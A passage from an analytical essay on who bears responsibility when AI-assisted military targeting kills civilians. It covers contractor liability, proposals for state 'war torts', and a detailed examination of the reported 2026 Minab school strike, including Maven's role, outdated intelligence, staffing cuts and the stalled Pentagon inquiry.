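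The court repeated an example from *Boyle* that may matter a good deal for AI. If the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but does not specify how to build it, the maker can meet the contract and still owe a duty to include a safety feature. Armies often buy software in much the same way. A contract might require the munition to identify 99% of launchers but leave the training data to the company. A claim that the company should have included buses in that data would then not conflict with anything the government ordered. The defence would also generally fail for a stock product, which could matter to companies that sell the same language model to armies and offices.

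How far courts will take this reasoning is uncertain. Hencely was an American suing over poor supervision, not a foreign civilian suing over a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* notes that the justices asked whether a challenged action could reasonably count as the military's own. Moving the munitions into a town was clearly the military's own action, so the families would have to limit their claim to the company's choices, and much of the evidence about those choices would probably be secret.

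### War torts

Crootof proposes that the state, rather than the maker, compensate victims. She uses "war torts" to mean serious violations of international humanitarian law that make a state responsible, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. For autonomous weapons, she would make the state strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The state could then try to recover the money from the maker under their contract.

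One argument for strict liability is that investigators may be unable to find out who was careless, or whether anyone was. Another is that it can influence how often an army uses a weapon, as well as how carefully. Suppose each mission over a town is worth 3 units to the army but causes an average of 5 units of harm to civilians, even when everyone takes reasonable care. If the army is liable only for negligence, it pays nothing and keeps flying. If it is strictly liable, it pays 5 to gain 3 and has a reason to stop. However, a government that fears losing a war may not respond to costs as a company would.

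Crootof suggests that a treaty could create a special tribunal where independent representatives could bring claims for victims whose own governments will not. She thinks states might accept this because they dislike admitting guilt more than paying. The United States offered money to the airliner victims' families within days but rejected accusations of a crime. This gives her proposal some support, but a state that offers money voluntarily may still refuse to let a tribunal order it to pay.

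The proposal also has a loophole. If strict liability covers only autonomous weapons, an army could avoid it by having the lieutenant press a button to confirm each target, even if she has no time to look. Crootof has since proposed a broader version, under which states would also pay for lawful acts that harm civilians. This would close the loophole, because the families' claim would no longer depend on who or what chose the bus, but governments would probably find it much harder to accept.

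### Who could be liable for the bus

The table assumes that nobody warned the colonel about buses unless it states otherwise.

| Who | For what | What someone must prove | Result in the bus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel, as the person who ordered the attack | War crime | Intent and knowledge, or recklessness in some courts | Unlikely, but possible if he ignored a specific warning |
| Colonel, as a superior | Failing to prevent or punish a crime | A crime by someone under his effective control, that he knew or should have known, and that he failed to act | No, unless a person under him committed a crime |
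| Colonel, under US military law | Dereliction of duty | A duty, that he knew or should have known about it, and that he neglected it | Likely |
| Lieutenant | War crime or dereliction | The same as for the colonel, based on what she knew and her own duties | Unlikely |
| Officials who approved the munition | Dereliction, or a crime under Corn's proposal | That they neglected a duty, or should have foreseen the fault and failed to limit it | Unlikely, since they approved it only for desert |
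| State | Reparation, usually owed to another state | An act by its forces that breached international law | Likely in principle, but hard to enforce |
| Maker | Damages | A defect or missing warning that caused the deaths, with no contractor defence | Unlikely, unless it hid the problem or caused it by its own choices |
| State, under Crootof's 2016 proposal | Compensation | A serious violation by its autonomous weapon, without proof of fault | Likely, if states adopted it |

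## The Minab school strike as a test of the division

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a small city near the Strait of Hormuz. Some facts about the strike are now well established, but most of what we know about its causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously about a Pentagon inquiry. In an invented case like that of the bus, the author can stipulate who read the tester's warning, but after a real strike, the armed force that carried it out holds most of the evidence of that kind.

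### The strike and the dead

American and Israeli attacks on Iran began at 9.45 that morning, according to US officials. Amnesty International UK cited the provincial governor as saying that the Shajareh Tayyebeh school came under attack an hour later. It was a school day, and Joseph Orenstein, in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

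A UN fact-finding mission of three independent experts published its findings on 17 September. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), a summary by the activist outlet YAC News, reports that one missile hit the school's lower floor and a second soon hit the floor above, where children had gone after the first blast. Weapons specialists identified the munition as an American Tomahawk cruise missile. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base beside it. Prospect (2026) refers to reports that the attackers selected and struck 13 structures, which is hard to reconcile with the mission's count.

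The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". That rules out a stray missile, but it does not show that anyone knew the building was a school, because officers who took it for a barracks would also have aimed at it.

Nobody has established the exact death toll. The mission's figure is at least 156. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Several UN human rights experts put the toll at 168 or more in a July letter to Israel published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026). Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175. The figures for children alone are closer together, at about 120 in a UN News article on Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission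 on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), and 123 in Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry.

The lowest count is 58, the number of victims the rights group Hengaw had confirmed by name after three weeks. Iran Prism (2026), a site that accuses Iran's government of inflating casualties, regards the gap between this and the higher counts as the main open question about the strike. But any early list of names was likely to be incomplete, because the government had shut down the internet, which stopped Amnesty's researchers from speaking to families. The mission's minimum of 156 seems the safest figure, although the mission relied partly on official Iranian statements.

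### A school on file as part of a naval base

The school stands on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images show that the two had been separate for about a decade, though analysts date the change differently. NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Human Rights Watch (2026) dates the wall to between February and September 2016. The Post adds that the school may still have had ties to the Guard's navy, but these would not by themselves make it a military target.

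American records still treated the building as part of the base. In March, a preliminary inquiry found that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to the Ground News aggregator page *Initial Pentagon findings suggest 'targeting mistake' led to U.S. missile strike*. The command had not checked the coordinates against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the armed forces with maps and satellite pictures.

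In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the inquiry, citing officials involved in it. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), lists the causes as old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives more detail from Bloomberg's account. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and his headline is stronger than his article, which lists AI as one of three failures, alongside old intelligence and staffing cuts.

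According to Bloomberg, an analyst noticed the changes at the school as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder also describes a missed note and a delay in moving between two databases that the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. The agency did not directly address these flaws when Bloomberg asked about them.

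Much like the tester who recorded the cancelled winter trials in an annex, the analyst wrote down what they knew, but neither warning reached the people who needed it. The analyst might have done more, perhaps by telephoning Central Command, but may have had no reason to doubt that the note would get through. An inquiry should ask who knew that the two systems did not exchange corrections, and what that person did to warn their users.

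### Checks that could have caught the error

The school was a fixed building, and the American government chose the day the war began, so its planners had less excuse for haste than a crew chasing a missile launcher along a road. A satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

Human reviewers would normally have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that if they had noticed anything odd, they would have sent the target for a further check by computer vision, which can detect changes between satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested this check at Minab. The order of the steps was also a weakness, because software that might have spotted the new wall ran only if a person was already suspicious, and a reviewer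 who saw only the old record had little reason to be.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare a recent image of a site with an old one, checking 1,000 sites would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. The 20-minute figure is invented, and some sites would take much longer. But even if the work took five times as long, the world's richest armed forces would struggle to argue that they could not have done it before a war they had planned.

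The Pentagon had recently cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026). The equivalent team at Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

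The cuts did not necessarily cause the deaths. One person working for a full 24 hours could spend less than 90 seconds on each of 1,000 targets. Ten people could spend only about 14 minutes on each, and might still have missed the school. Current and former members of the programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian casualties in Iran. They were more confident that it would have brought transparency and an immediate inquiry. Defense Secretary Hegseth is therefore answerable for the cuts whether or not they caused the deaths, because he removed people who might have caught the error and would have helped to explain it.

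### What Maven contributed

The Tomahawk that hit the school flew to coordinates that people had given it, so Minab is a poor example of the dangers of autonomous weapons. However, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The relevant software is Maven, which helped staff prepare the target lists.

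On one reading, Maven passed on an old error too quickly for people to catch it. Bloomberg's account supports this reading. With Maven's help, staff built and vetted lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. If both the officials and Palantir are right, some of the staff relied on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. This looks like automation bias, but it is also a failure to assign the check to anyone. The officials who brought Maven into service and trained its users should have told them what it did not check. Palantir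 would share the blame if its sales staff or its screens had encouraged the mistake.

On the other reading, the failure was institutional and would have happened without AI. Semafor's unnamed sources blame people. The database was wrong for years, nobody compared the images, and planners have attacked the wrong building before without such software, as when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would also have been an obvious first-day target in almost any campaign against Iran.

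If staff had compared the old and new images, they would very probably have found the school, with or without Maven. Removing Maven would have left the wrong label in the database, and a slower staff might or might not have questioned it. So the failure to compare the images explains this strike better than the software does.

But Maven's speed made this kind of strike more likely. Suppose one target record in 500 is so out of date that acting on it would kill civilians, and nobody checks the records. A force that attacks 100 targets has about an 18% chance of at least one such strike. If it attacks 1,000, the chance is about 86%. Leaders who use software to attack more targets also need to check more records, or accept more wrongful deaths.

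O'Connor reports that former officials believe the systems largely worked as programmed and that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. That may be true of the analysts, but it does not excuse whoever decided how fast they had to work.

Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets but that humans approved the strike, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, published by the aggregator Particle.news. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, also believes that a person made the final decision.

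This means that someone exercised authority over the strike. Whether that person was responsible in the fuller sense depends on what they could see and do. An officer who saw only a map reference and the label "naval base" was in the same position as the captain who approved the flour warehouse in 20 seconds, while one who had current pictures and never opened them was in the major's position. Publishing the approval record would settle much of this.

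### Who held each function

The table divides the failures among seven functions. The entries on data, verification and staffing rest on several accounts, and those on intent and limits depend partly on interpretation.

| Function | What seems to have gone wrong | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Leaders may have treated the number and speed of strikes as success | The president and the defence secretary |
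| Limits | Planners could put a building on the list without a recent image of it | Central Command, under rules set above it |
| Data upkeep | The record was about ten years out of date, and a correction from 2019 went astray | The Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Verification | Nobody compared the record with current imagery | Central Command's targeting staff and their superiors |
| Approval | Someone approved the school building as a target | The commander, or an officer with delegated authority |
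| Pace | Staff had minutes for work that once took hours | Those who ordered the opening assault, and Central Command |
| Staffing | One civilian-harm specialist remained at Central Command | The defence secretary |

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, faulted the leaders' intent. He told O'Connor that they had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that targeting systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. Hegseth had made "lethality" a top priority, according to ProPublica's account of how the civilian-protection programme ended. Such an intent does not order anyone to bomb a school, but tired staff learn from it which mistakes will get them into trouble. An analyst who delays a strike to look at new pictures loses the commander a target that passing the old record would have added to the day's total.

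There is less evidence about limits. Shortly after the war began, Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" and said they interfered with winning. He may have relaxed rules that mattered at Minab, but his remark does not establish that he did. Even a strict ban on attacking schools would not have helped while the database listed the school as part of a base. A limit on the age of the evidence might have helped, such as a rule that nobody may approve a fixed target near homes without an image from the past month.

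Central Command cannot pass all the blame to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Under the Joint Chiefs' targeting rules, the commander bears the risk even when intelligence agencies vet a target. The agency still has to answer for its own records, since other commands presumably rely on them too.

Although many people were involved, the strike does not look like a true responsibility gap. The failures were familiar, and careful people could have corrected most of them. Outsiders can't yet divide the blame among individuals. Some people at the lowest levels may have lacked the time or authority to do better, but the people who decided pace and staffing plainly had both.

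### Whether anyone has answered

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. He later said he did not know enough and was willing to live with "whatever the report shows", The Daily Beast reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Hegseth and the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, all said that the United States would not "deliberately target" a school or civilians, according to Lawfare. Denying intent answers a charge of murder, but it does not address the more serious question here of whether those responsible took enough care.

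The Pentagon chose a general from outside the chain of command of those involved to lead the inquiry, which was a sensible safeguard. But the inquiry then slowed, and CNN's Cohen reported in July that it had sat with a military command for months. Within a week of the strike, staff had finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated American responsibility. Leaders had put off ordering the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened. Those analysts usually come from the Defense Intelligence Agency, so they would have been examining a failure in their own agency's database.

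In June, Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that the public was "no closer to getting answers". Members of Congress had sent Hegseth 20 questions about civilian protection, with a deadline of 9 July. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation.

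By 17 September the administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the findings, according to the Associated Press. In June the UN mission had asked the American government for information and meetings but received no reply. Its report urged the United States to pay full reparations to the victims, but the mission has no power to order payment.

General Votel accepted responsibility for the raid in Yemen without waiting for a court. A similar statement about Minab would have carried little legal risk for the government, because it would not have admitted a crime, and it would have given the families someone to question. Hegseth's position makes such a statement harder, because he oversees the department that holds the report and made the staffing cuts it reportedly criticises.

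### Where the lawyers differ

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission noted that it had not seen the Pentagon's findings. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) summarises the mission's finding as based on a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

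Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is harsher. It still calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and says that the United States, Israel and Iran undoubtedly all committed war crimes during the conflict.

The usual legal definition of an indiscriminate attack, one that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military target, poses an obvious difficulty for the mission. These missiles hit the intended building, which the planners apparently thought was military. The mission's defenders could reply that aiming precisely at a building without finding out what it is protects civilians no better than firing blindly. This is a strong moral argument, but a criminal charge would depend on whether recklessness is enough, which courts have not settled, and on what particular officers knew. The case would be much stronger against an officer who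 had read the 2019 note and approved the strike anyway.

The case that the United States broke the law as a state is simpler. Orenstein argues that the failure to keep intelligence current and verify it before approving a strike on a fixed site by itself violates Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, which requires precautions in attack. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes his conclusion that calling the strike a simple accident does not resolve the matter. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. It could argue that feasibility depends on the pressures of the moment, but that argument is weak when the building was visible in commercial satellite images and the attacker chose the date.

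In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* whether the available evidence shows a violation of humanitarian law. They dealt with American accountability in a second article. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, warns that the law of war is not suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. He is right about the first days, but by September much of the remaining uncertainty about the Minab strike came from the government's decision not to publish what it knew.

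### Using AI to check the intelligence

Several of the changes reported since the strike rely on more AI. Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target to "identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The change is weak evidence that the company was at fault, since a careful company would make the same change after someone else's mistake. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, and some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for people to review. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which still had only nine staff in July, has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

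The new check on targets could fix a real fault. Before the strike, reviewers apparently compared images only when they suspected a problem. Software could compare them for every target, even across 1,000 sites, without fatigue, and it should be able to detect a playground visible in satellite images.

It could also repeat the problem, because staff who already expected Maven to catch old intelligence now have better grounds for expecting it, and may check less carefully themselves. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and human reviewers catch six, leaving four. If software independently caught 80% of errors and the reviewers stayed as careful as before, the expected number remaining would fall to 0.8. If the reviewers relaxed and caught only 10%, 1.8 would remain, still fewer than without the software. But if the software caught only 30% and the reviewers relaxed in the same way,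 6.3 would remain, more than without the software. With reviewers catching only 10%, the software would have to catch about 56% of the errors to break even.

Whether software can catch outdated target records depends partly on which sources it can access. A program connected only to the main database would have missed the 2019 note, just as the planners did. Even with access, it might miss some outdated records, so Central Command could test it by planting outdated records of known schools and clinics in practice target lists. Someone also needs the authority to hold a strike when the software flags a target, and anyone who overrules the flag should be named in the record.
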